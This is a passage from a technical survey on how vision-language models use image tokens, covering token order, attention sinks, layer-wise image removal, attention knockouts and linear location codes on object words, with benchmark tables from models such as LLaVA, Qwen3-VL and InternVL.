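*ASAP* (2026) also relaxes the mask between visual tokens, with a smaller penalty for attending to more prominent ones. Because this is part of a pruning method, the effect of the mask is hard to isolate. Wang and colleagues instead change the mask to let visual tokens attend to the question, but not to later visual tokens.

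With two-way attention among visual tokens, a shuffle can affect the answer only by changing the tokens' position ids. If each token keeps its own ids, reordering the tokens leaves the output unchanged, apart from rounding.

### A second copy of the image

Repeating the image also gives visual tokens access to the whole image, and it needs no retraining. In a causal backbone, every patch of the second copy can attend to the entire first copy. In *Ask Twice, Look Twice*, Abhinandan, Galeotti and colleagues (2026) gave models the image, the question, the image again and the question again.

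They ran the second copy in three orders: forward, reversed along with its position ids, and randomly permuted with each patch's two-dimensional ids preserved. The table also includes a prompt with the question both before and after a single image. NaturalBench and Winoground group their questions into sets of four image-text pairs, and a model scores on a set only if it gets all four right. POPE scores each question separately. All figures are percentages.

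| Benchmark and model | One image | Second copy forward | Reversed | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NaturalBench, Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.0 | 37.4 | 37.4 | 38.0 |
| NaturalBench, Gemma-3-27B | 25.3 | 25.5 | 25.2 | 24.9 |
| Winoground, Qwen3-VL-8B | 37.5 | 40.3 | 41.0 | 40.3 |
| Winoground, Gemma-3-27B | 25.3 | 31.8 | 29.8 | 31.2 |
| POPE, Qwen3-VL-8B | 88.4 | 88.9 | 88.9 | 88.8 |
| POPE, Gemma-3-27B | 83.8 | 83.4 | 83.5 | 83.4 |

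Where the second copy helped, its order made little difference. Abhinandan and colleagues connect the small remaining differences to the models' masks. Qwen3-VL applies the causal mask to visual tokens, so patches in a reversed copy can attend to neighbours that the mask blocks in the forward copy. Gemma-3 already uses two-way attention within each image, so reversal should add nothing. On Winoground, reversal raised Qwen3-VL's score from 40.3% to 41.0% and lowered Gemma-3's from 31.8% to 29.8%.

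The directions of the score changes fit the masks, but the evidence is weak. Winoground has 400 groups, so the changes amount to three more correct groups for Qwen3-VL and eight fewer for Gemma-3. On the 1,900 groups of NaturalBench, reversal left Qwen3-VL's score unchanged. The explanation also predicts no effect in Gemma-3, yet Gemma-3 showed the larger change.

A whole-image view does not fully explain why the second copy helps, either. Gemma-3 has that view from the start, yet it gained 6.5 points on Winoground from the second copy, compared with 2.8 for Qwen3-VL. In another test, Abhinandan and colleagues put the question before both copies of the image, which gave the second copy a whole-image view without repeating the question. Qwen3-VL's NaturalBench score rose only from 27.0% to 28.1%. However, the model processes a question poorly when it is that far from the answer, which may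 have hidden some of the benefit.

The experiment also disrupts order less than an ordinary token shuffle because the first copy of the image stays in its normal order. It shows that order matters little once every patch can attend to a complete, ordered copy, but not that a single shuffled copy would work as well.

### Orders learned in training

The order of visual tokens during training can have a lasting effect on a model. In *Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention*, Xing, Li and colleagues (2024) trained two models with a shortened version of the LLaVA procedure. One received image patches in the normal order, and the other received them in reverse, from the bottom-right patch to the top-left. They then cropped 3,000 objects from photographs, pasted each into a plain grey image at 144 different places, and asked the models whether the object was there.

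Reversing the order in training moved the weak region from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. The normal model did worst when the object was in the top-left corner, with 1,013 correct answers out of 3,000, and best when it was in the third row from the bottom, with 1,563. The reversed model did worst in the bottom-right corner, with 1,091, and reached 1,489 in the third row from the top.

Xing and colleagues attribute the weak region to RoPE, which tends to reduce attention between distant tokens. In both models, the weak corner holds the visual tokens farthest from the question. But those tokens also come first in the sequence, so they have the least context under the causal mask. This could explain part of the corner's weakness, but probably not the differences farther into the image, since Wu and colleagues found that the shortage of context fades after the early patches.

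To reduce these differences, Xing and colleagues give each concentric square ring of patches a single position id, numbering from the edge to the centre, so a 24-by-24 grid needs only 12 ids. They also change the mask so that inner patches can attend to outer ones and patches on the same ring can attend to each other. Wang and colleagues object that this design assumes the centre of an image matters most.

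A model trained this way scored 86.9% on the standard version of POPE, compared with 81.4% for the LLaVA-1.5 baseline. Most of that gain is probably due to the low baseline figure, which comes from an earlier paper. Yuan and colleagues list LLaVA-1.5-7B at 86.8%, almost the same as the concentric model.

The results on long image descriptions are more encouraging. The share that mention an absent object fell from 46.2% to 43.0%, while the share of real objects mentioned stayed at about 80%. GQA accuracy rose from 62.0% to 63.1%, but TextVQA accuracy fell from 58.2% to 57.8%. A model can therefore learn to use a very different order about as well as the normal one, and perhaps slightly better.

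*REOrdering Patches Improves Vision Models* (2025) also finds that the patch order used in training can affect performance. It compares six fixed orders, including columns, spirals and diagonals. Its models are image classifiers, so the size of the effect may not carry over to vision-language models.

In *DeepSeek-OCR 2* (2026), Wei, Sun and Li let the encoder learn an order from a document's content. The encoder produces a new sequence of vectors, each of which can draw on the whole page and on the vectors before it. The overall score on OmniDocBench, a test of document reading, rose from 87.36 to 91.09, and the reading-order error fell from 0.085 to 0.057. But the new encoder also replaces CLIP with a small language model, so the gain may not come from order alone.

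In all of these experiments, the weights could adapt to a consistent order during training, so the results don't show what happens when an already trained model receives its tokens in an unfamiliar order. If the order instead changes at every training step, the model has no fixed arrangement to learn, which may be why the 3D model in *Pts3D-LLM* lost about four points under random ordering.

### Why many orders can serve

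A token shuffle does not reduce the total amount of exchange between visual tokens. With 576 visual tokens there are 165,600 pairs, and in any order one member of each pair can attend to the other. The losses that Kim and colleagues found without any exchange are therefore a poor guide to the loss a shuffle should cause.

A shuffle changes which patches supply the context. If a patch needs only a few others of the right kind, it will usually have them before it in a random order. This would explain how the exchange can be useful and still tolerate different orders. It also fits with the early-patch penalty fading quickly and two-way attention bringing only modest gains. The first few patches in the sequence would still lack context, but after a shuffle they would be scattered over the image instead of lying together in the top-left corner.

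Shuffling probably does more harm with charts and small text. A number can extend over several adjacent patches, and patches from elsewhere in the image cannot supply its missing digits. This could be part of why LLaVA-NeXT and LLaVA-OneVision do much worse on charts after a shuffle, though wrong position ids could cause the same drop without any change in what the visual tokens exchange.

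## How attention to the image falls after the early layers

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the share of the text tokens' attention that goes to the image drops sharply after the first two of the backbone's 32 layers. One explanation is early absorption, in which the text tokens already contain the necessary visual information by then, so the visual tokens matter little in later layers. Attention weights alone cannot establish this, and tests on newer models suggest that the image stays useful in much deeper layers than the early drop implies.

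### Three measures of attention

Most studies start from the weights a_ij, the attention from text position i to token j. The image's share of attention is the sum of these weights over all visual tokens,

A_i = Σ_{j visual} a_ij,

usually averaged over heads and text positions within a layer. Dividing the share by the number of visual tokens gives the attention per token. With 576 tokens, an image can have a low figure per token and still receive most of the attention.

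Neither measure shows how much each token contributes, which also depends on its value vector. If W_O is the linear map that follows the weighted sum, the size of what token j adds to position i is

a_ij ‖W_O v_j‖.

This is called norm-weighted attention. A token with a large weight but a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing.

### The first measurements

The best-known figures come from Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2*. They measured the attention from LLaVA-1.5-7B's output tokens on 1,000 image-text pairs from tasks that included captioning and question answering. In the first two layers, a visual token received on average half as much attention as a system prompt token. In the other 30 layers, it received 0.21% as much as a system prompt token, and the system prompt as a whole received 85% of all attention.

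LLaVA-1.5's system prompt has about 35 tokens, so the image as a whole received roughly eight times as much attention as the system prompt in the first two layers. In the later layers, the image received only about 3% of the attention, although visual tokens made up 64% of the input.

Chen and colleagues concluded that many visual tokens could be removed after layer 2. Their pruning method, FastV, ranks visual tokens by the attention they receive and deletes the lowest-ranked. The table shows results for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The two caption columns give CIDEr scores, which measure overlap with human captions, and the other two give accuracy in percent.

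| Visual tokens removed | Nocaps captions | Flickr30k captions | A-OKVQA | MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8 | 67.9 | 76.7 | 34.8 |
| Half, at random, before layer 1 | 100.9 | 65.5 | 75.3 | 34.3 |
| Half, after layer 2 | 99.7 | 67.5 | 77.0 | 34.4 |
| 90%, after layer 2 | 72.1 | 43.7 | 70.1 | 35.0 |
| 90%, after layer 5 | 88.6 | 59.3 | 70.6 | 33.9 |

Removing half the visual tokens after layer 2 did almost no harm, but this is weak evidence that the text tokens had already received the information they needed from the image. Removing a random half before the first layer, when the text tokens had received none, also did little harm, so half the visual tokens seem to be redundant at any depth. Removing 90% is more informative, because captions were much worse when the tokens were removed after layer 2 than after layer 5. The model must therefore still have been using them in layers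 3 to 5.

The attention ranking also added little. In a retrained LLaVA-1.5-7B, deleting a random half of the image tokens after layer 2, instead of the lowest-ranked half, lowered the four scores by only 0.2 to 1.7 points.

Shaolei Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-Mini*, found a similar decline in four LLaVA models. In the early layers, attention was spread widely over the image. In the deep layers, only some visual tokens still drew noticeable attention, and more than 80% of attention went to instruction tokens. The researchers infer that the instruction tokens have absorbed the visual information by then and that the model gets it from those tokens.

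That inference is incomplete because their instruction category includes the system prompt. In LLaVA-1.5, the system prompt comes before the image, so the causal mask prevents its tokens from carrying any information about the image. The same objection applies to Chen and colleagues' suggestion that a few "anchor" tokens collect the image's content in the early layers and attract attention later, because the strongest anchors in their attention maps are in the system prompt. The question tokens could have collected information from the image, but the 80% and 85% figures don't show how much attention those tokens received.

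### Attention that carries little information

A better explanation for the system prompt's large share is an attention sink, a token that attracts a lot of attention whatever its content. A head's softmax weights must sum to one, so its attention has to go somewhere even when no token is useful, and attention to a sink with a tiny value vector adds little to the head's output. The model still depends on sinks, though. When Chen and colleagues removed the first half of the system prompt, the Nocaps score fell from about 100 to 17.5.

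A growing sink can lower the image's share of attention even if the balance between image and text stays the same. Suppose the sink receives 10% of the attention in one layer, the image 60% and the remaining text 30%. If the sink receives 80% in the next layer and the image and text keep their two-to-one ratio, the image's share falls to 13%. The image still supplies two thirds of the content if the value vectors of image and text are equally long, but both contribute less in absolute terms. The early fall could therefore partly reflect heads that attend less to both image and text.

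Some visual tokens are sinks too. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examined visual tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B that received high attention even when they were unrelated to the word being processed. The same tokens received high attention whatever the word was, and most were in the background of the image. Their internal states had extreme values in the same two of 4,096 dimensions as the marker that opens the text sequence, which is a known sink.

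Kang and colleagues then stopped the text from attending to these visual sinks, and the model's performance barely changed. Blocking the same number of random visual tokens reduced performance significantly. The sinks' norm-weighted contribution was also well below that of other visual tokens, despite their high attention weights.

The importance of visual sinks varies widely among newer models, according to Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*. They counted a visual token as a sink if it lay outside the object in question and received at least 100 times its equal share of the attention to the image. At the layer where sinks were strongest, they took the following shares of the attention to the image:

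| Model | Share taken by sinks |
|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 76% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 66% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 24% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 12% |
| InternVL3-8B | 2% |

The two InternVL models share a vision encoder but have different language backbones, which suggests that the backbone largely determines whether sinks form. In the models with strong sinks, the visual sinks' keys pointed in nearly the same direction as the main text sink's key. When Dengjia Zhang and colleagues removed that direction from the keys, the freed attention went back to the text sink, and accuracy changed by at most three points in Qwen3-VL-8B, Qwen3-VL-4B, InternVL3.5-8B and Pixtral-12B. In those models, the visual sinks had supplied 3% to 16% of the attention output, measured by its norm.

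Gemma-4 is an exception. In most of its layers, a token can attend only to a limited window of recent tokens, so the text sink is often out of reach. A few visual tokens act as sinks instead, but their value vectors are of ordinary size, and removing these sinks changes the model's output. High attention to an irrelevant patch can therefore affect the output.

The two sink studies reach different conclusions about whether the attention on visual sinks is wasted. Kang and colleagues moved part of it to other visual tokens in selected heads and raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy on GQA from 62.0% to 63.5%. Dengjia Zhang and colleagues also forced freed attention onto the image, which raised attention to the relevant object by a factor of up to 2.6 but did not improve accuracy. The two groups tested different models on different tasks, so both results may hold.

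### A different curve from norm-weighted attention

Norm-weighted attention falls later. *Phase Diagram of Vision Large Language Models Inference* (Wei, Shi and Inoue, 2024) studied LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, an older model that condenses each image into a small set of vectors. For the last text token, norm-weighted attention built up through the middle and deeper layers, then dropped suddenly in the last few.

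This curve is an imperfect measure of how much information the text tokens get from the image. It covers all preceding tokens, and the first few receive far more attention than the rest. Hidden states also tend to grow in magnitude with depth, so an addition of the same size changes them proportionally less in a late layer. Still, a small attention weight in a deep layer does not prove that the token contributes little.

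Houjing Wei and colleagues also measured the average cosine similarity between visual and text states. It rose in the first layers, dipped between about layers 3 and 10, rose again and then fell. They interpret this as early alignment of the two kinds of token, followed by processing within each kind, deeper exchange of information between them and preparation of the output. However, states can be similar without having exchanged information, so this interpretation needs other evidence.

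In *Accelerating Multimodal Large Language Models via Dynamic Visual-Token Exit and Empirical Findings*, Qiong Wu and colleagues (2024) plotted attention within and between image and text tokens in four models, including LLaVA and InternVL models. Attention between image and text was high in the first layers and then fell, while tokens of each kind attended mainly to their own kind. Attention between image and text later resumed and fluctuated until the last layer. On this account, the model reads from the image again after the early fall.

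### Early layers or middle layers

Lee and colleagues tested how much each layer matters by adding random noise to its states, one layer at a time. They scored each layer by how much performance dropped, using the best result from ten noise samples. On MMStar, the layers below the sixth mattered most. Lee and colleagues conclude that the lowest quarter of the backbone is crucial to performance.

Part of this result follows from the design, because noise added in an early layer passes through every later layer and can do more damage. In a second test, noise at visual positions did more harm than noise at text positions until about layer 8, and less after that. This is consistent with image information moving into the text positions, but text states also matter more near the output because the model generates its answer from them.

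*DeepInsert* reaches the opposite conclusion. Choraria, Wu and colleagues (2025) measured attention to the image in LLaVA-7B on multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly. The last prompt token and the first answer token both interacted with the image mainly in the middle layers.

Choraria and colleagues omit the first two layers from their main figure, but their complete plot shows strong attention to the image in those layers. They argue that this early attention is peculiar to LLaVA and largely redundant. To test whether a model needs its early layers to process images, they trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 in which the visual tokens enter the language model partway through. On average, models with entry at layer 4 matched or slightly exceeded the original, and those with entry at layer 8 scored about 1% lower. Late entry also worked fairly well with the original weights,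 without retraining.

These experiments show that a model can skip the early layers for visual tokens, but an ordinary LLaVA may still use those layers, since a retrained model can do the same work in later ones. *LatentLens* (2026) found that in six open models, visual tokens already resembled text states from later layers when they entered the backbone. In Qwen2-VL-7B, the closest match was layer 4. The first few layers may therefore have little left to do to visual tokens, even if text positions attend to those tokens there. This would help explain why the layers are so easy to skip.

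Much of the disagreement comes from how the studies combine attention heads. Suppose each layer has 32 heads. In an early layer, every head gives the image 40% of its attention. In a middle layer, one head gives the image 80% and the other 31 give it 2% each.

| Layer | Average over heads | Highest head |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 40% |
| Middle | 4.4% | 80% |

The average suggests that reading ends by the middle layers, but the maximum suggests that it peaks there. For the last prompt token, Choraria and colleagues averaged only the five most active heads in each layer, so their measure is closer to the second column. Chen and colleagues averaged over all heads.

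Both patterns seem to occur in Qwen3-VL. Jiang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *V-CoLA*, found that the average proportion of attention to visual tokens in Qwen3-VL-8B declines rapidly in the early layers. Sammani and Deligiannis (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning*, instead measured the head with the highest attention to the image in each layer of the Qwen3-VL models. They found that this attention peaks in the middle layers and is much weaker in the early and late ones. They also measured from different text positions, the tokens of long generated answers, so the choice of heads may not explain the whole difference.

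The early and middle layers may also use different information from the image. Shaolei Zhang and colleagues found that attention in LLaVA's early layers is broad, which would suit forming a general impression of the scene. Dengjia Zhang and colleagues excluded the first quarter of the layers when they looked for each model's strongest sinks, because attention there did not yet single out the object in question. Models therefore seem to find the relevant object in later layers.

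The ranking of visual tokens by attention also changes with depth. In models for 3D scenes, *GeoGR* (2026) found that tokens that received little attention at first increasingly moved into the top half in later layers. A method that deletes the tokens with the least attention in layer 2 could therefore remove some that the model would have needed later.

### How long newer models need the image

Average attention to the image falls early in LLaVA, Qwen3-VL-8B, and the InternVL model that Qiong Wu and colleagues tested. But this fall is a poor indicator of when a model no longer needs the image.

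Sammani and Deligiannis removed all visual tokens from the last 5, 10 or 15 layers of eight models and kept them out while the models generated their answers. They tested the models on mathematics (WeMath), logic (LogicVista), mixed questions (MMStar), and illusions and false premises (HallusionBench). The table gives the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B, which has 36 layers.

| Benchmark | Image in all layers | Removed from last 5 | Removed from last 10 | Removed from last 15 |
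|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeMath | 72.3% | 73.1% | 70.5% | 52.1% |
| LogicVista | 50.9% | 47.5% | 40.0% | 26.1% |
| MMStar | 68.0% | 67.5% | 64.5% | 57.2% |
| HallusionBench | 73.8% | 73.5% | 71.3% | 68.9% |

Removing the image from the model's last five layers usually had little effect on accuracy. Removing it from the last 15 lowered accuracy by 20 points on WeMath and nearly halved it on LogicVista, even though text tokens could still attend to the image in the first 21 layers. InternVL3.5-8B also lost 12 to 13 points on these two benchmarks, but only 3.5 on HallusionBench. In Qwen3-VL-32B, which has 64 layers, removing the image from the last 15 cut LogicVista accuracy from 51.6% to 25.7%, while removing it from the last 10 lowered it only to 49.1%. A model can therefore still make use of the image more than three quarters of the way through its layers.

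The image can be removed at an earlier layer for simpler tasks. Qiong Wu and colleagues found that the best layer for removing it from LLaVA-1.5 was 16 on ScienceQA and 25 on the text-reading benchmark TextVQA. On GQA, removing it at layer 24 lowered performance by only 0.5% in the 7B model and 0.6% in the 13B model. They also found that the best layer varies between questions in the same task.

Answer length also matters. *Do Vision Language Models Need to Process Image Tokens?* (2026) found that models that process the image in fewer layers still predict single-token answers fairly well but do worse on longer ones. In a long answer, each new token can attend to the image again. Sammani and Deligiannis found that this attention was strongest during the first few tens of generated tokens. Removing the image from every layer once the model had generated 50 tokens lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's LogicVista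 accuracy from 50.9% to 34.4%, but removing it after 200 tokens lowered accuracy only to 49.1%. Attention to the image averaged over a long answer will therefore be lower than attention measured at its start.

Attention to the image falls later in Qwen3.5-9B, a hybrid model. Some of its layers replace softmax attention with linear attention, which compresses all earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory. In the softmax layers, Jiang and colleagues found that attention to the image stays substantial into the middle of the network and falls only in the deeper layers. The softmax weights don't measure any image information that reaches the text tokens through the compressed memory.

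Jiang and colleagues also removed all visual tokens from Qwen3.5-9B at several depths:

| Layer at which the image was removed | MMBench | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.6% | 83.7% |
| 12 | 80.4% | 90.6% |
| 24 | 85.2% | 92.3% |
| Never (32 layers) | 85.6% | 92.2% |

ScienceQA accuracy was 83.7% even with the image removed after the first layer, so most of its questions require little use of the image. When early removal does little harm on such a benchmark, the reason may be that the questions need little visual information rather than that the model extracts it quickly. MMBench is a better test, and on it the model had extracted most of the visual information it needed by layer 12 and nearly all of it by layer 24.

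## How image information moves into text positions

Researchers have tested early absorption by removing visual tokens, blocking attention and replacing internal states, which gives more direct evidence than examining attention weights. In the models they tested, text positions receive image information, including object locations, mostly by the middle layers. But some answers still depend on the visual tokens in much later layers.

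### Removing the image halfway through

Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Multimodal Large Language Models with Visual Tokens Withdrawal for Rapid Inference*, deleted all the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B after layer 16 of 32. Only text tokens remained in the second half of the model, so any image information that reached the answer had to be in text positions by then. They compared several conditions on the yes-or-no questions of MME:

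| Condition | MME score |
|---|---|
| Image in all layers | 1866.10 |
| No image | 970.89 |
| Blank white image in layers 1 to 16 only | 845.39 |
| Real image in layers 1 to 16 only | 1872.43 |

The model's scores with the real image in only the first 16 layers and with the image in every layer differed by 6 points, which is negligible on a scale that runs to 2,800.

The score without an image, 970.89, is the baseline. Lin and colleagues take it as a sign that the model can answer some questions from the text alone, but it is close to what guessing would score. MME pairs each image with one question whose answer is yes and one whose answer is no, and gives extra credit for getting both right. Random answers would score about 1,050, and giving the same answer every time would score 700.

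With the blank image, the score fell below even the baseline, so the model needs more than just any 576 visual tokens in its early layers. Lin and colleagues conclude that misleading information from the blank image had moved into the text. Another possible explanation is that the blank image made the model answer "no" more often, which would push the score towards 700. In either case, the blank image affected the answers even though its tokens were absent from the second half of the model.

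Removing the tokens at other depths shows when this transfer happens. The next table gives accuracy in percent, except for MME.

| Visual tokens removed | AI2D | ScienceQA | MMBench | POPE | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 55.21 | 69.61 | 64.09 | 85.83 | 1866.10 |
| At layer 16 | 55.44 | 69.66 | 64.00 | 85.96 | 1872.43 |
| At a random layer from 8 to 24 | 55.36 | 69.21 | 55.61 | 76.05 | 1741.34 |

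If removal at layer 16 does no harm, removal at a later layer should do none either, so the losses in the last row must come from removal at layers 8 to 15. If every layer was equally likely to be chosen, removal in that range lowered scores by an average of about 21 points on POPE and 18 on MMBench. Much of the information these questions need must therefore reach the text positions between layers 8 and 16, later than the "first few layers" in which Lin and colleagues place the transfer.

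ScienceQA would have given a different impression because it depends little on the image. Accuracy was still 69.0% when the image was removed at layer 12.

Removing the image partway through also did little harm in two other models. Qwen2-VL-2B lost 1.9 points on MMBench and almost nothing on POPE when the image was removed after layer 18 of 28. InternVL2-4B lost nothing on MMBench and 0.3 points on POPE when it was removed after layer 16 of 32.

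The information that moves into text positions seems to include location. On MME's questions about position, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 128.33 with or without the image in the second half of its layers. LLaVA-NeXT-7B fell from 143.33 to 133.33, but MME has only 60 such questions, and two changed answers could account for the whole drop.

These experiments do not show which text positions hold the information. It could be in the words of the question, or it could have moved directly from the image to the last position before the answer in the first 16 layers.

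### Blocking the question's view of the image

An attention knockout can distinguish these routes. Zhang, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*, used it on four LLaVA models and report mainly on LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has 40 layers. They chose six types of question from GQA, with about 920 questions per type, and kept only those that the model answered correctly. They then blocked attention between two groups of tokens in a window of nine layers and measured the relative change in the probability of the answer,

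change = (p_blocked − p_normal) / p_normal.

The window moved through the model one layer at a time.

Blocking the question tokens from attending to the image lowered the answer's probability when the block was applied in either of two separate parts of the model. When the window of blocked layers was centred on layers 0 to 4, the probability fell by an average of about 60%. When it was centred near layer 10, the probability fell by about 21% for four of the six question types, and by less for questions that compare two objects or combine them with "and" or "or".

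Zhi Zhang and colleagues then separated the image patches inside the boxes around objects relevant to the question from all other patches. Blocking the other patches accounted for most of the early drop, and blocking the object patches accounted for most of the later one. They infer that the question tokens first receive general information about the whole image and then specific information about the relevant objects.

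After that, the information moves to the last position. Blocking the last position from attending to the question lowered the answer's probability for all six question types, mainly in the middle layers, and by up to about 30% for questions such as whether a door is wood or metal. Blocking it from attending to the image had little effect, apart from a slight drop for open questions about attributes, such as which part of the image a dog is in.

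The answer becomes readable at about the same depth. Zhi Zhang and colleagues converted the last position's state at each layer into word probabilities, and found that the correct answer's probability rose from near zero to between 20% and 70% around the middle layers. The answer first appeared in lower case, and later layers capitalized its first letter.

The layer numbers are approximate, and the two stages could overlap, because a nine-layer window centred on layer 4 covers layers 0 to 8 and one centred on layer 10 covers layers 6 to 14. An object usually covers a minority of the patches, so blocking all the others removes more of the image than blocking the object does. It also disturbs attention more, especially in the early layers, where attention to the image is highest. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, less information moved from the other patches in the first stage, so the size of the early effect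 varies even between closely related models.

A large drop in probability also doesn't necessarily change the answer. A 60% drop from 0.90 leaves a probability of 0.36, which may still be higher than that of any other word. This could help explain why Choraria and colleagues found that visual tokens can skip the first few layers with little loss of accuracy.

### Seat or patch

In *Understanding Information Storage and Transfer in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Basu, Grayson and colleagues (2024) studied factual questions about pictures, such as naming a film by "this director". They used attention weights and value vectors to measure how much each visual token contributes to the last token of the phrase that refers to the picture. In LLaVA-7B, the contributions were highest in the first attention layer and came mainly from the last visual tokens, 540 to 576. This held on all three of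 their datasets.

In a 24-by-24 grid, those tokens are the bottom row and the right half of the row above it. Basu and colleagues suggest that they may summarize the image information relevant to the question, but the architecture makes this unlikely. Visual tokens come before the question, so the information they hold cannot depend on it. In the first layer, they also have not yet exchanged any information within the backbone, so any summary would have to come from the encoder.

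Two other explanations are more plausible. RoPE may lead the model to attend more to the last visual tokens because their position ids are closest to the question's. Alternatively, the vectors of the bottom patches may attract attention wherever they are in the sequence, because of the encoder's position code or what photographs usually show at the bottom.

Shuffling the tokens would distinguish between these explanations. Each patch has a 1-in-16 chance of landing in the last 36 positions, so on average only about two of the 36 bottom patches would remain there. If the high contributions still came from the end of the sequence, which would now hold patches from all over the image, position in the sequence would be responsible. If they came from the bottom patches in their new positions, the vectors would be responsible.

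This measurement can depend on a visual token's position id but not on its place in the input sequence, because in the first layer every visual token still has its original vector and the question tokens can attend to all of them. Reordering the visual tokens while each keeps its position id should therefore leave the pattern unchanged.

If the pattern did follow the vectors, turning the picture upside down before it enters the encoder would show whether the encoder's position code or the picture's content causes the pattern. High contributions from the new bottom row would suggest the position code, while high contributions from what used to be at the bottom would suggest the content.

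Basu and colleagues did not run such a test. In *The Unseen Bias*, attention gathers near the bottom of the image and moves after retraining with smaller visual tokens, which makes distance a reasonable guess. But the retraining also changed the vectors, so distance may not be what caused the shift.

Basu and colleagues also found that, in LLaVA, attention in layers 16 and 17 then carried most of the information from the phrase about the picture to the last position. The knockouts also place this step in the middle layers.

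### Location codes on object words

For a shuffled model to answer questions about layout, the text positions need to receive more than the identity of the objects. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, found that they also receive location. (Raphi Kang leads this group, which is separate from the one that studied visual sinks.)

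They first ran a model on a photograph and on its mirror image, with the same question about left and right. At one layer, they replaced some of the states from the original run with those from the mirrored run and let the model continue. They measured the shift in its answer as

shift = (P_original − P_patched) / (P_original − P_mirrored),

where each P is the model's log probability for the originally correct word. A shift of 0 means that the replacement had no effect, and 1 means that the model answered as it did for the mirror image.

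Replacing the visual tokens had a strong effect in early layers that faded with depth, while the effect of replacing all the text tokens grew in later layers. Replacing only the words for the two objects changed the answer in a narrow band of middle layers. The object words seem to hold the objects' locations for part of the computation, before the result moves to other positions.

Raphi Kang and colleagues then isolated the location information. They placed images of objects at each of the 16 places in a 4-by-4 grid, on random backgrounds, and recorded the state φ of the object's word in the question. For object o at place p, the location code is the difference from that object's average over all places,

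Δ_o(p) = φ_o(p) − average of φ_o over the grid.

Subtracting the average removes what the word "cup" has in common across images. Averaging Δ_o(p) over many objects then gives a code for the place itself. In the middle layers, the 16 codes formed an approximate grid when the researchers plotted them along a horizontal and a vertical direction.

Location codes also appeared when the question was only whether an object was in the image, so models seem to attach location to object words by default.

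To test whether models use these codes, the team edited them in 11 models processing photographs. Without changing the image, they added the code for one side to an object word and subtracted the code for the other side. This reversed the model's preference between the right answer and its opposite in a median of just under 65% of cases, compared with 29.5% for random vectors of the same length.

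The edits were very strong because the team scaled each code to five times the length of the state it modified. This probably explains why random vectors also changed so many answers. The effect still depended on which words were edited. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, editing object words changed 72% of answers, while editing the words "left" and "right" changed 48%. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the figures were 46% and 26%.

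Location codes also help explain ordinary mistakes. When LLaVA-1.5-7B answered wrongly, the codes on its object words were more likely to point in the wrong direction. Inserting the correct codes at layer 1 raised LLaVA's accuracy on synthetic images by 13.4 points, so the later layers can apparently use a correct location when they receive one.

### Deriving the codes from the patches

Raphi Kang and colleagues explain the codes with a short derivation for a single attention head. Suppose the vector of the patch at place p is the sum of a content part and a position part,

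x_p = s_p + Pψ(p),

where s_p describes the content, ψ(p) is a list of position features and the matrix P converts them to the width of the model. (The full version also includes a small error term.) The word for an object gives patch p an attention weight a_p. With the value map W_V and the output map W_O, the head adds the following to the word's state:

Σ_p a_p W_O W_V x_p = W_O W_V Σ_p a_p s_p + M Σ_p a_p ψ(p), where M = W_O W_V P.

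The last term is an attention-weighted sum of the positions that the patches carry. Raphi Kang and colleagues assume that nearly all the attention goes to one patch, p*, which contains the object. The addition then simplifies to

W_O W_V s_p* + Mψ(p*).

Now move the same object to every place in the grid and subtract the average. The content part is the same each time and cancels out, which leaves

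Δ(p*) ≈ M(ψ(p*) − ψ̄),

where ψ̄ is the average of the position features. Nothing on the right depends on which object it is, which explains why one set of codes works for many objects. If the later layers read this code along a direction that separates "left" from "right", the model can produce the correct word.

The conclusion does not really need the assumption about attention, which is unrealistic because most objects cover several patches and some attention always goes elsewhere. Let ψ(p) be a single number that runs from −1 at the left edge to 1 at the right edge. Suppose a cup is at −0.8 and receives 60% of the attention to the image, while the other 40% is spread evenly. The weighted sum is 0.6 × (−0.8) + 0.4 × 0 = −0.48. With the cup at 0.8, the sum is 0.48. If the cup received only 10% of the attention, the sums would be −0.08 and 0.08, so diffuse attention weakens the code without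 changing its direction.

Raphi Kang and colleagues mention RoPE as one possible source of ψ, but the backbone's RoPE rotates only queries and keys, and the sum above consists of values. RoPE can therefore change the weights a_p but cannot add position information to x_p. The position features must already be in the visual tokens, either from the encoder or from earlier exchange between tokens in the backbone.

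As evidence for the link, the team fitted a linear map from each model's position encodings to its location codes. A map of rank 3, which can use only three independent directions, explained 85% of the variance in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 90% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. This evidence is weaker than it seems because the team tested the map on the data used to fit it, a 4-by-4 grid has only 16 places, and any two smooth descriptions of a grid will resemble each other.

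Better evidence comes from Enhao Cui and colleagues, who reversed most left-right answers by mirroring the position codes without changing the pixels. However, they did not measure the codes on object words, so no single experiment has yet traced a location from the encoder's position code to the word.

### From visual tokens to words to answers

Song, Paperno and Gatt (2026), in *Who Is Left of Whom?*, tested the part of this path inside the backbone. They used pairs of images with two or three coloured shapes, in which the two shapes in question swap places. In one experiment, they replaced the visual tokens with those from the other image. This shifted the location codes on the object words in later layers, as the derivation predicts, and often reversed the answer. In another, they left the visual tokens unchanged and edited the location codes on the words.

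| Model | Answers reversed, all visual tokens replaced | Answers reversed, only the objects and their strips replaced | Answers reversed, codes on words edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 62.9% | 34.0% | 75.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 69.1% | 11.6% | 93.8% |
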